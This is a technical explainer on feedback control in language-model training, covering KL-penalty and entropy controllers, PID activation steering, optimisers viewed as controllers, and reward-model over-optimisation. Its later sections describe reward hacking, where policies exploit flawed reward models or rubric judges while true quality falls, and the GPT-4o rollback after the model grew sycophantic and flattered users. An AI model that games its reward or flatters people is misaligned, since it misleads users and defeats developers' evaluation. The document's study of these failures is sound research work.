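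Many developers set β to zero, especially for models that solve problems step by step or use tools. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. Without a reference model, the training program also doesn't have to run a second network on every answer.

One reason is that these models often train on *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, because the policy can gain less by shifting towards outputs that are scored wrongly. The success of these recipes without a KL penalty is therefore weak evidence for dropping it when training against a reward model.

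The penalty can also slow learning. Lambert and colleagues measured this in TMax, a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe uses no penalty (β = 0). A controller that applies the penalty only when needed might still help, but Lambert reports no test of one.

Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to keep a model fairly close to the original. Lambert cites research in which many solutions worked for the new task, and training settled on ones with a low KL divergence from the starting point. Lambert's example of a healthy run is a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for about a million answers with β = 0. The reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated. Developers still monitor the KL in such runs, since a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

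For models that use tools, a different kind of drift has become more urgent. A fast inference program writes the answers, often with a slightly older copy of the policy, while a separate program computes the updates. Small numerical differences between the two programs widen the gap between the policy that writes the answers and the one being updated. The current policy is then trained on answers it might not have written. In TMax, there were no instabilities below five turns of interaction, but they became more common beyond ten.

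The KL penalty measures the policy's drift from the reference model, not this mismatch between the sampler and the policy, so tuning β better would not help. A policy can stay close to its reference while its updates use unsuitable answers, or drift far from it while the sampler and policy agree perfectly.

Recent methods act on individual tokens. *Divergence proximal policy optimization* (DPPO), which Lambert describes, leaves a token out of the update if the sampler and the current policy assign it probabilities that differ too much. It measures this by the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. If a rare token goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, but the difference is only 0.0009. GLM-5 and Kimi use related rules. These rules don't accumulate error, so they cannot wind up, but they can discard useful data if the threshold is too strict.

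### Where a controller is worth the trouble

The strongest case for a controller is an experiment that has to compare runs at the same KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues wanted this across random seeds, and Hollinsworth and colleagues across model sizes and lie detectors. Without a controller, they would have had to search for a suitable β for each combination. At 405 billion parameters, Hollinsworth and colleagues could run only one seed per setting, so a separate search would have taken a great deal of compute. Their check with a fixed β shows that their conclusions did not depend on the controller.

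A controller can also help when the scale of the reward changes during training, or when nobody is available to adjust β, as when *Pixelis* continues learning from new questions. Here, the floor on β and the quality of the KL estimate probably matter more than a derivative term. For a single run with a familiar reward model, a fixed β is simpler, and a developer can take a good value from an earlier run that used a controller. In the five runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median β stayed between 0.09 and 0.20, close to the fixed value of 0.1 in the earlier study that Hollinsworth and colleagues extended.

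## PID control of entropy, activations and other quantities in learned systems

Researchers have also applied feedback control to the randomness of a language model's answers and to the activations inside a model as it runs. Others have pointed out that the optimiser is itself a controller. All of these systems share the same terms, but their limits and risk of windup differ.

### Policy entropy and its collapse

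*Policy entropy* measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. For a batch of sampled answers, it is the average of

−log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

A policy that is always certain has an entropy of zero. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a choice split 98 to 2 has about 0.1.

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce a policy's entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the relation between a token's probability and its score. Rewarding a token that was already likely makes the policy more certain, while rewarding a rare token makes it less certain. Because a pretrained model already favours many of the right answers, training rewards likely tokens more often.

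When the entropy gets very low, the policy stops finding new solutions. This is called *entropy collapse*. It is especially harmful in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Identical answers get identical scores, so the policy learns nothing from them. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, GRPO removed nearly 90% of the policy's entropy over training.

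A common remedy is to add an entropy bonus with a fixed weight to the objective. Like a fixed β, this is open-loop control, but the right weight changes during training.

### EntroPIC

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, use a proportional-integral controller to hold the entropy at a target. They start from the observation that answers with above-average scores ("positive samples") tend to lower the entropy, while answers with below-average scores ("negative samples") tend to raise it. Their controller multiplies the effect of positive samples by 1 + α and that of negative samples by 1 − α, where

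α(t) = K_P e(t) + K_I × (sum of errors before step t)

The error e is the measured entropy minus the target. If the entropy is too high, α becomes positive and training puts more weight on positive samples. At α = 1 it uses only positive samples, and at α = −1 only negative ones.

In the final version, the controller changes the weights only for tokens with a probability above 95%. Petrenko and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is sensible because reinforcing a rare token can raise the entropy, so a controller that acted on all tokens would sometimes move the entropy in the wrong direction. With very likely tokens, a positive α reliably lowers the entropy. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the 95% threshold also gave steadier training than a 50% threshold or no threshold.

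### Why proportional control leaves an error

The stability argument treats the entropy as a quantity that accumulates changes:

e(k+1) = e(k) − C α(k) + D

C is the strength of the controller's effect on the entropy. It depends on the learning rate, the size of the scores and the policy's current probabilities. D is the drift, the change in entropy per update when α is zero.

Under proportional control, α = K_P e, so the entropy settles where

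e = D / (C K_P)

If the entropy tends to fall, D is negative and the entropy settles below its target. This is the same steady-state error as in the heated room. With an integral term, the error can be zero while the sum of past errors supplies α = D/C.

Yang and colleagues conclude that proportional control is enough for *on-policy* training, in which the current policy generates all the answers it is trained on. In *off-policy* training, a slightly older policy generates them, and the mismatch causes drift. But their on-policy proof assumes that D is zero at the target, and entropy kept falling in their on-policy runs without a controller. A proportional controller should therefore leave some error in on-policy training too, although it may be small.

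For proportional-integral control, they prove that the error goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and the gains are moderate. Working through the equation above gives exact conditions for the sum as the method defines it:

0 < K_I < K_P and C (2K_P − K_I) < 4

Integral control alone fails the first condition because the entropy accumulates changes too, which puts two integrators in series. Yang and colleagues use K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01, which easily satisfy the condition. Avoiding oscillation also requires C to be at least 4K_I/K_P², or 0.04 with these gains. The proof treats C as constant, but C changes with the policy during training.

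### Results with EntroPIC

The main experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. The entropy target was 0.1 nats per token, and there was no KL penalty. Each update used 512 prompts with 8 answers per prompt, and 2,000 steps took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. AEC is a competing method that uses an entropy bonus.

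| Training | Method | Average accuracy | Problems solved in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | GRPO | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| On-policy | AEC | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| On-policy | EntroPIC | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Off-policy | GRPO | 49.3% | 69.4% |
| Off-policy | EntroPIC, proportional only | 52.2% | 72.2% |
| Off-policy | EntroPIC, proportional-integral | 54.7% | 73.2% |

The off-policy rows test the integral term separately, which none of the projects that control the KL divergence did. Proportional control alone raised accuracy by 2.9 points, but the entropy missed its target. Adding the integral term brought the entropy to the target and raised accuracy by another 2.5 points. The extra gain may come just from the higher entropy, in which case a proportional controller with a higher setpoint might do as well, though the developer would have to find that setpoint.

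The table omits the spread across training runs and uses the best checkpoint of each run, which makes a noticeable difference. In a separate test with the same target of 0.1, EntroPIC reached 57.4% average accuracy after 2,000 steps and solved 72.5% of the problems at least once. Raising the target to 0.3 lowered the average accuracy to 56.0% but raised the share solved at least once to 75.5%. The best setpoint therefore depends on whether a user will sample one answer or many.

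Yang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with an entropy target of 0.4. Its average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 65.4%, compared with 63.7% and 62.1% for two other models trained from the same starting point. On a coding benchmark, EntroPIC raised the score from 28.3% to 40.9%, while the other two models fell to almost zero. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the preserved entropy, but the training recipes differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the controller's effect.

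### Windup in EntroPIC

The published code limits α to between −1 and 1 but keeps adding errors to the stored sum, so the integral can wind up. Limiting only the copy of a multiplier that reaches the policy is the same mistake.

The risk is greater when the entropy is too high. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so with a target of 0.1 the error is never lower than −0.1, and α would need at least 900 updates to reach −1. But entropy can rise without a comparable limit. If it stays at 0.6 for 300 updates, the error is 0.5 and the integral term grows to 1.5. When the entropy returns to 0.1, α is still at its limit of 1 and keeps pushing the entropy down. The integral term falls by at most 0.001 per update and must drop below 1.1 before α can leave the limit, which takes at least 400 updates.

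In the reported runs, the entropy stayed close to its target, so this probably did not happen. Conditional integration would prevent it.

### Adaptive clipping

Petrenko and colleagues control the entropy through PPO's clipping limits, which are ε_high for fractional rises in a token's probability and ε_low for fractional falls. The upper limit mainly affects rare tokens. With ε_high = 0.2, a token at 1% can rise to 1.2%, while a token at 90% would reach 100% before it reached the limit. A higher ε_high lets rare but successful choices become common sooner, which tends to raise the entropy.

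An existing method, DAPO, uses this effect with fixed limits of 0.2 below and 0.28 above. The adaptive version, ADAPO, keeps the lower limit fixed and adjusts the upper one after each iteration:

- if the entropy is below its initial value, multiply ε_high by 1.05, up to a maximum of 0.32;
- if the entropy is above its initial value, multiply ε_high by 0.95, down to a minimum of 0.2.

This is integral control of log ε_high using only the sign of the error. It resembles PPO's old doubling rule for β, but it has no range of errors within which ε_high stays fixed, so ε_high keeps moving up and down by about 5% even when the entropy is almost exactly right. Each update starts from the clamped value, so the rule cannot wind up. ε_high can cross its whole range in ten updates.

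A second method, REPO-R, adds a term to each token's score that favours rare tokens. The weight of this term, ζ, doubles when the entropy is below its initial value and halves when it is above. When ζ gets very small, its sign flips so that it can lower the entropy. An implementation has to swap the doubling and halving while ζ is negative, because the rule as written would double ζ when the entropy is too low and so lower it further.

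Petrenko and colleagues tested the methods on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates apps. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Entropy controller | Tasks completed | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 46% | −64% |
| GRPO with REPO-R | Yes | 49% | −9% |
| DAPO | None | 51% | +40% |
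| ADAPO | Yes | 53% | −2% |
| RLOO (on-policy) | None | 53% | +4% |
| GSPO (clips whole answers) | None | 56% | +2% |

The controllers held the entropy well, but the gains in completed tasks were modest. ADAPO beat DAPO by 2 points, with standard deviations of 2 and 3 points. GSPO completed the most tasks and kept its entropy almost constant without any controller. The benefit was clearer when training continued on a different task. Models whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO learned the new task poorly, while models trained with REPO-R learned it much better.

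The strongest argument for feedback is that a numerical detail most developers would never check can reverse the entropy's drift under a fixed ε_high. A common training library rounds log probabilities to 16 bits, which on average makes the measured rise in a token's probability slightly too large. Tokens then hit the upper limit too early, and the entropy falls. With ε_high fixed at 0.28, DAPO's entropy collapsed before Petrenko and colleagues fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise number format, and rose rapidly afterward. A controller that measures the entropy can correct for either drift, as long as ε_high has enough range.

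### PID Steering

*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour without training it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer outputs a vector, called an activation, for every token. Adding a suitable vector to these activations can, for example, make the model's answers less toxic. This vector is often the average activation on examples of the desired behaviour minus the average on examples of the undesired behaviour.

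Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers as steps in time. The setpoint at layer k is the average activation on desired examples, and the measurement is the average on undesired examples. With r(k) as setpoint minus measurement, their method, PID Steering, adds the vector

u(k) = K_P r(k) + K_I (r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_D (r(k) − r(k−1))

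Several earlier steering methods use only the first term, so they are proportional controllers.

The average error changes from layer to layer approximately as

r(k+1) = A(k) (r(k) − u(k)) + w(k)

A(k) describes the layer's average effect on a small change in its input, and w(k) contains what this average leaves out, such as differences between prompts. With only the proportional term (K_P = 1), the controller cancels the present error at every layer, but the next layer adds w again. The integral term builds up a correction that cancels a steady w in advance, except for any part of w that no input to the layer could produce.

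This is feedback control only while the researchers compute the vectors, and only in the sequential version, where they apply the corrections to the earlier layers before measuring the error at the next one. In the non-sequential version, they measure every layer without any corrections, so there is no feedback. A typical user then adds the stored vectors to the activations for every new prompt without measuring an error for that prompt.

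### Integral overshoot across layers

The integral term can push the activations past their target. Errors in the early layers all point in roughly the same direction, so their sum is already large by the time the error reaches zero. Nguyen and colleagues show this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and in a randomly initialised model with 150 layers. Proportional control left a steady error. Adding the integral term removed it but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term greatly reduced. The overshoot was not due to windup, because they set no limit on the control input u(k).

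The paper's proof that the derivative term never increases the first overshoot assumes that controllers with and without the term reach the peak with the same error and the same accumulated sum, which is not generally true. In a one-dimensional example with A = 1, w = 0, K_P = 0.5, K_I = 0.1 and an initial error of 1, the overshoot is 0.267 without a derivative term and 0.261 with K_D = 0.1. The derivative term slows the approach, so the sum reaches 1.70 instead of 1.65, which cancels most of the benefit. The large reduction in overshoot in the paper's experiments is better evidence than the proof, but it depends on the gains and the model.

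Nguyen and colleagues measured toxicity on 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The table shows the share of continuations that an automatic classifier labeled toxic, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | No steering | Proportional steering | PID Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |

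Proportional steering accounts for most of the reduction. The further reduction from the integral and derivative terms is about as large as the standard deviation between runs, although a language model judge also rated PID Steering best on both models. Under PID Steering, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 53.1% to 51.3% for Gemma and from 65.3% to 64.5% for Llama. Proportional steering caused similar losses.

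In a sweep of the gains on the Gemma model, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain K_I rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off. A small derivative gain helped mainly when K_I was high. PID Steering can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests slightly more than earlier steering vectors do, so more accurate control does not by itself make a model safer.

### Optimisers as controllers

Gradient descent, the basic method for training a network, changes the parameters x at each step by

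x(k+1) = x(k) − α g(k)

where g is the gradient, the slope of the training loss, and α is now the step size. The algorithm comes to rest where the gradient is zero, so the gradient can serve as the error. Researchers disagree on which kind of controller this is.

Hu and Lessard (2017), in *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods*, call it pure integral control. They take the parameters as the controller's output, and adding up all the steps gives

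x(k) = x(0) − α (g(0) + g(1) + … + g(k−1))

They argue that integral action is necessary for zero steady-state error, since nobody knows the best parameters in advance.

In the supplemental materials to *A PID Controller Approach for Stochastic Optimization of Deep Networks*, An, Wang and colleagues (2018) use the other convention, treating the update as the controller's output and the gradient as the error. Gradient descent is then proportional control, because its update, −α g(k), is proportional to the present gradient. Adding the updates to the parameters becomes part of the plant. *Tannenbaum's gain-margin optimization meets Polyak's heavy-ball algorithm* (2024) makes this division explicit by putting the accumulator in the plant and leaving the controller to be designed around it.

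Both descriptions fit the same algorithm. The names shift by one place, as they did for the adaptive KL penalty:

| Part of the update | Name if the output is the update | Name if the output is the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Present gradient | Proportional | Integral |
| Change in the gradient | Derivative | Proportional |
| Decaying sum of past gradients (momentum) | Integral | Integral with a lag |

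Both conventions are valid, but gains and tuning rules from one can't be applied to the terms with the same names in the other. Both remain in use. *A Passivity-Based Analysis of First-Order Momentum-Based Methods* (2026) treats the whole algorithm as the controller, as Hu and Lessard do, while *An Improved Adaptive PID Optimizer with Enhanced Convergence and Stability* (2026) still calls momentum the integral term.

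Momentum speeds up training when successive gradients agree, but it can carry a parameter past its best value. An and colleagues add a term for the change in the gradient to reduce this overshoot. They report up to 50% faster training on standard image classification tasks with competitive accuracy. The developer has to choose a separate gain for the added term.

### Conditional integration in an optimiser

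Wang, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *SPI-Optimizer*, borrow an anti-windup rule instead. They first tried a version of conditional integration that switches momentum off whenever the gradient exceeds a threshold. On two test functions, this performed almost entirely between plain gradient descent and ordinary momentum, and the best threshold depended on the function. Their final rule compares signs, separately for each parameter:

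v(k+1) = m v(k) + α g(k) if v(k) and g(k) have the same sign, and α g(k) otherwise

x(k+1) = x(k) − v(k+1)

Here v is the accumulated step and m is the momentum. When a parameter passes its best value, the gradient changes sign and the rule discards the old momentum. The rule is therefore closer to a dual restart than to ordinary conditional integration, which keeps the stored sum.

For the loss x², starting from x = 1 with a step size of 0.012 and a momentum of 0.9, ordinary momentum overshoots by 0.33. The sign rule reduces the overshoot to 0.06 without changing how long x takes to first reach zero.

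Wang and colleagues report that the rule needed up to 40% fewer passes through the data on image classification and lowered the error by up to 27.5%. They also prove that it converges faster than ordinary momentum on smooth, strongly convex losses with suitable settings. The rule adds no new parameter, but it depends on the sign of a noisy gradient, which can flip by chance in small batches and make the rule discard useful momentum. Training on sampled answers from a language model, where gradients are very noisy, would be a hard test for it.

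The rule is a remedy for windup, but this system has no saturation because nothing limits the step v. The rule therefore prevents ordinary overshoot. The table compares this system with the others.

| System | Setpoint | Sensor | Limits | Can it wind up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntroPIC | Chosen entropy | Entropy of a batch | α between −1 and 1 | Yes, because the sum of errors has no limit |
| ADAPO | Initial entropy | Entropy of the latest answers | ε_high between 0.2 and 0.32 | No, because each update starts from the limited value |
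| REPO-R | Initial entropy | Entropy of the latest answers | Size of ζ between 0.0001 and 0.05 | No, for the same reason |
| PID Steering | Average activation on desired examples | Average activation on undesired examples | None stated | No, but the sum can cause overshoot |
| Momentum | Zero gradient | Gradient of a batch | None | No, but old gradients can cause overshoot |
| SPI-Optimizer | Zero gradient | Gradient of a batch | None | No, and it discards momentum that opposes the gradient |

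## Missing a target and over-optimising a reward model

The controllers described so far act on quantities that a training program can measure, such as KL divergence or entropy. When one of them overshoots, the measured quantity visibly passes its setpoint in the training log. Over-optimisation is not visible in this way, because the reward model's score keeps rising and the KL divergence may sit exactly on its target while the answers get worse.

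Better control can fix overshoot, but it doesn't change what the reward model measures. Overshoot and over-optimisation are easy to confuse because both look like a process that has gone too far, and because people often describe over-optimisation in control terms.

### The argument that reward hacking is windup

Over-optimisation is often called *reward hacking* when a policy exploits a particular flaw in its reward. The tianpan.co blog post *The Reward Model Your Production Fine-Tune Loop Learned to Game* (2026) describes fine-tuning from user feedback as a control loop. The model is the process, the reward signal is the sensor, the fine-tuning step is the controller, and the setpoint is "higher reward". If the sensor misses part of what the developer cares about, a controller that pushes hard enough will drive the process towards behaviour that scores well but neglects that part.

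It is tempting to go a step further and call the result integral windup. The argument would run like this:

1. Training against a reward model is a feedback loop.
2. The loop accumulates, because the policy's parameters are the sum of all past updates.
3. At some point the answers stop improving, however high the score climbs.
4. The loop keeps adding updates that do no good, as a saturated controller keeps adding errors.
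5. Anti-windup should therefore prevent reward hacking.

Training against a reward model is a feedback loop in which the parameters accumulate updates, but it has no setpoint. The goal is simply a higher reward, so there is no score at which the error reaches zero. The gradient of the objective is zero only at a maximum of the score or where a KL penalty balances the push toward a higher score, and the answers are not necessarily at their best at either point.

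Over-optimisation is a fault in the sensor rather than saturation of the actuator, even if maximisation is treated as a loop with an unreachable setpoint, like the heater that could not reach 12. The heater's growing control signal had no effect on the room, but in over-optimisation every update still changes the policy's answers and raises their score. The quality of the answers levels off, and no part of the loop measures it.

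Training against a reward model also has no stored error to discharge before the loop can respond. If a developer replaces a flawed reward model with a correct one, the next update already pushes toward better answers, apart from some leftover momentum in the optimiser. The policy may need many updates to recover, but each one takes effect immediately.

Most anti-windup rules, including back-calculation, would therefore have no effect, but a leaky integral would. Its counterpart in training is to pull the parameters slightly back toward the reference model at every update. This limits drift much as a KL penalty does, but it provides no way to tell how much drift is too much.

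A biased sensor is a better comparison, but a constant bias harms only the controller. A constant error in the KL estimate makes the controller miss its target, whereas a reward model that scores every answer 0.2 too high still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is still right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point with a reward model that equals the true reward plus a constant. In maximisation, the harmful errors are those that grow in the direction training pushes.

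| | Overshoot | Integral windup | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The measured quantity passes its setpoint | The stored sum grows while the actuator is at its limit | The score rises while quality falls |
| How a developer can tell | The error changes sign | The computed and applied signals differ | A separate, trusted evaluation gets worse |
| What helps | Damping or a lower integral gain | Anti-windup | A better reward model, or less optimisation |

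### How quality rises and falls with drift

Most later work builds on the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human judgments throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which they did not use to train it.

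They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score first rose and then fell under both methods. For reinforcement learning, they fitted

R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n the formula is d (a − b d), with different values of a and b.

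Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't hold near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the reward model does not explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance, an answer that scores one point higher on the proxy is half a point better on average, so more optimisation never makes the answers worse.

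### A perfect controller at the wrong setpoint

The true reward peaks where the slope of the curve, a − b − b log d, is zero. This gives log d = a/b − 1. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72.

| KL divergence, in nats | d | True reward | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 74% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 | 96% |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 100% |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 | 90% |
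| 30 | 5.48 | 0.82 | 60% |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose a controller holds the KL divergence at exactly 16 nats, but the true reward is 10% below its peak. The error is zero and β is steady, so the log shows no sign of a problem. Better tuning would not recover the lost reward, because it only affects how closely the controller keeps the KL divergence to its target.

The developer can't locate the peak from the KL divergence alone. If b were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the peak would move from 7.4 to 20 nats, and 16 would be too low. In the experiments, b fell steadily as the reward model got larger, while a stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. The size of the policy mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This supports using one target for policies of different sizes with the same reward model, although two sizes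 are limited evidence.

A run can pass the peak quickly. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. In the example, a run that reaches the peak at update 1,000 would reach a KL divergence of 16 nats by about update 1,470 and lose its whole gain by update 2,720.

### What a KL penalty changes

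Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of different strengths, the gold score at any given KL divergence did not measurably change. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would. The proxy score at a given divergence rose, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

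If the result holds generally, a controller for β can move the policy along the curve but can't raise the curve. A developer with one reward model could then get an equally good policy by training without a penalty and stopping at the right time. A controller would still be convenient, for instance when a run has to continue for other reasons.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a good KL target for one method may be a poor one for another. Gao and colleagues point out that a change irrelevant to the reward can add a lot of divergence, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour considerably.

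Retraining the reward model does raise the curve, because it corrects the sensor, which no change to the controller can do. If a developer collects fresh comparisons k times at equally spaced distances, the formula predicts an extra gain of b d log k. In the example, a policy that travels to d = 4 in four stages would gain 4.0 instead of 1.23. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

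### What later work confirmed and changed

Quality also rises and then falls in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the same formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula fitted with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the logarithm is not essential.

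Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the pattern with a newer kind of reward, in which a language model checks each answer against a list of criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to a separate benchmark. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge on the same benchmark kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell about 22 points from its peak.

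Their remedy is to leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each update, so the policy can't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. On the science benchmark, the policy's score still fell after its peak, but leaving out about half the criteria reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies three ways of choosing among sampled answers and proves that the expected true reward has at most one peak as optimisation against a flawed reward increases. Depending on the flawed reward's errors, the expected true reward can also rise throughout or fall from the start. The paper's method for finding the best amount of optimisation needs a set of answers with known true rewards.

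#### How far the preference data can carry a policy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that the average gain is at most

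σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't select very strongly. The second applies because a finite number of comparisons can identify only a limited number of good answers.

The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A hundred times as many comparisons justify only about 4.6 more nats, and doubling the data justifies 0.7. The rule doesn't give the setpoint's actual value, because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

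Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score closely followed the square root of log M, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the two fit that proxy's data almost equally well. They selected and reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy, and left tests with policy training and human preferences for future work.

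#### Why distance is a poor guide

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted a policy's answers by whether every token was plausible given the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons when all tokens were plausible, and in 58.1%, not far above chance, when any were not. Answers with implausible tokens became more common as training went on.

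Their method discourages those implausible tokens directly. In their tests, the gold score kept improving at KL divergences where it had already begun to fall in runs with an ordinary KL penalty. This suggests that how far a policy can move from the reference model before the reward model becomes unreliable depends on the direction in which it moves.

An experiment in legal reasoning shows how short the trip can be. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports these measurements from early in a training run:

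| Update | KL divergence (approximate) | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

This policy's KL was far below 0.15, the target in two of the projects described earlier, so a controller with that target would have kept the penalty low, or lowered it further, as accuracy fell. The accuracies come from only 84 questions, so each is uncertain by about five points. But a larger test on 320 questions confirmed that accuracy had fallen by the end of training. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

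*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows theoretically that if a reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score under a KL penalty with no real improvement over the original model. The open reward models it tested did not appear to have such errors, though future reward models might.

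### Turning the peak into a setpoint

Maximisation has no setpoint, but a developer can add one. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues set a target for the reward model's score at the value beyond which a higher score no longer means better answers. They call this value the *proxy point*.

They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. The first, METEOR, measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a human reply. The second checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. Their trusted evaluation was the average of six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the human reply and three of variety.

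To find the proxy points, they first trained policies on one reward at a time, and in both cases the evaluation rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation as a function of both reward scores and took its highest point, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These joint values differed from the peaks found for each reward separately, because the two rewards are correlated, and worked better than those peaks.

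The most successful version, ξ-PPO, keeps the policy as close to the original as possible while holding both scores at their proxy points. Each score has a Lagrange multiplier, which can become negative to lower the score if it gets too high. The applied weights stay between −1 and 1. The researchers used little momentum when updating the multipliers, because more momentum kept the weights high for too long after the policy had met its targets.

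ξ-PPO and a variant that treats the proxy points as minimum scores both achieved better evaluations than ordinary PPO over five seeds. Each approach had the same number of preliminary runs, ten, to find its settings. ξ-PPO also remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. A fixed set of reward weights is tuned for one length of run, but a target score still applies if the run continues. Another version, which maximised both scores up to their proxy points, was unstable and did less well.

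A developer could get much of this benefit by stopping training at the peak if there were only one reward, but when there are several, their scores reach their useful limits at different times and no single stopping point suits them all. Handling several rewards is therefore a stronger reason to use a controller than holding the KL divergence steady.

Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version of the method needs some access to the trusted evaluation, and that in practice this might mean pausing training to ask people. They also chose their evaluation to make over-optimisation occur, not to reflect human preferences. The results therefore show that the control method can work, but not that the dialogue improved.

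Searching for the target scores within a single training run reduced the computation needed. The search picks a pair of targets, trains until the policy reaches them, checks the evaluation and then picks a better pair. It sometimes settled on a local maximum, and it still needed evaluations throughout. The method amounts to a slow outer control loop with the trusted evaluation as its sensor, around a fast inner loop with the reward model as its sensor.

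Dai, Chen and colleagues later tried the constrained approach on a 7-billion-parameter model. The multipliers held the proxy score near its threshold, which was the controller's setpoint, but the gold score kept changing. Many policies have the same average proxy score, and a policy can replace good answers with ones that merely score well without changing that average, so meeting the setpoint was no longer a reliable sign of quality.

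### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

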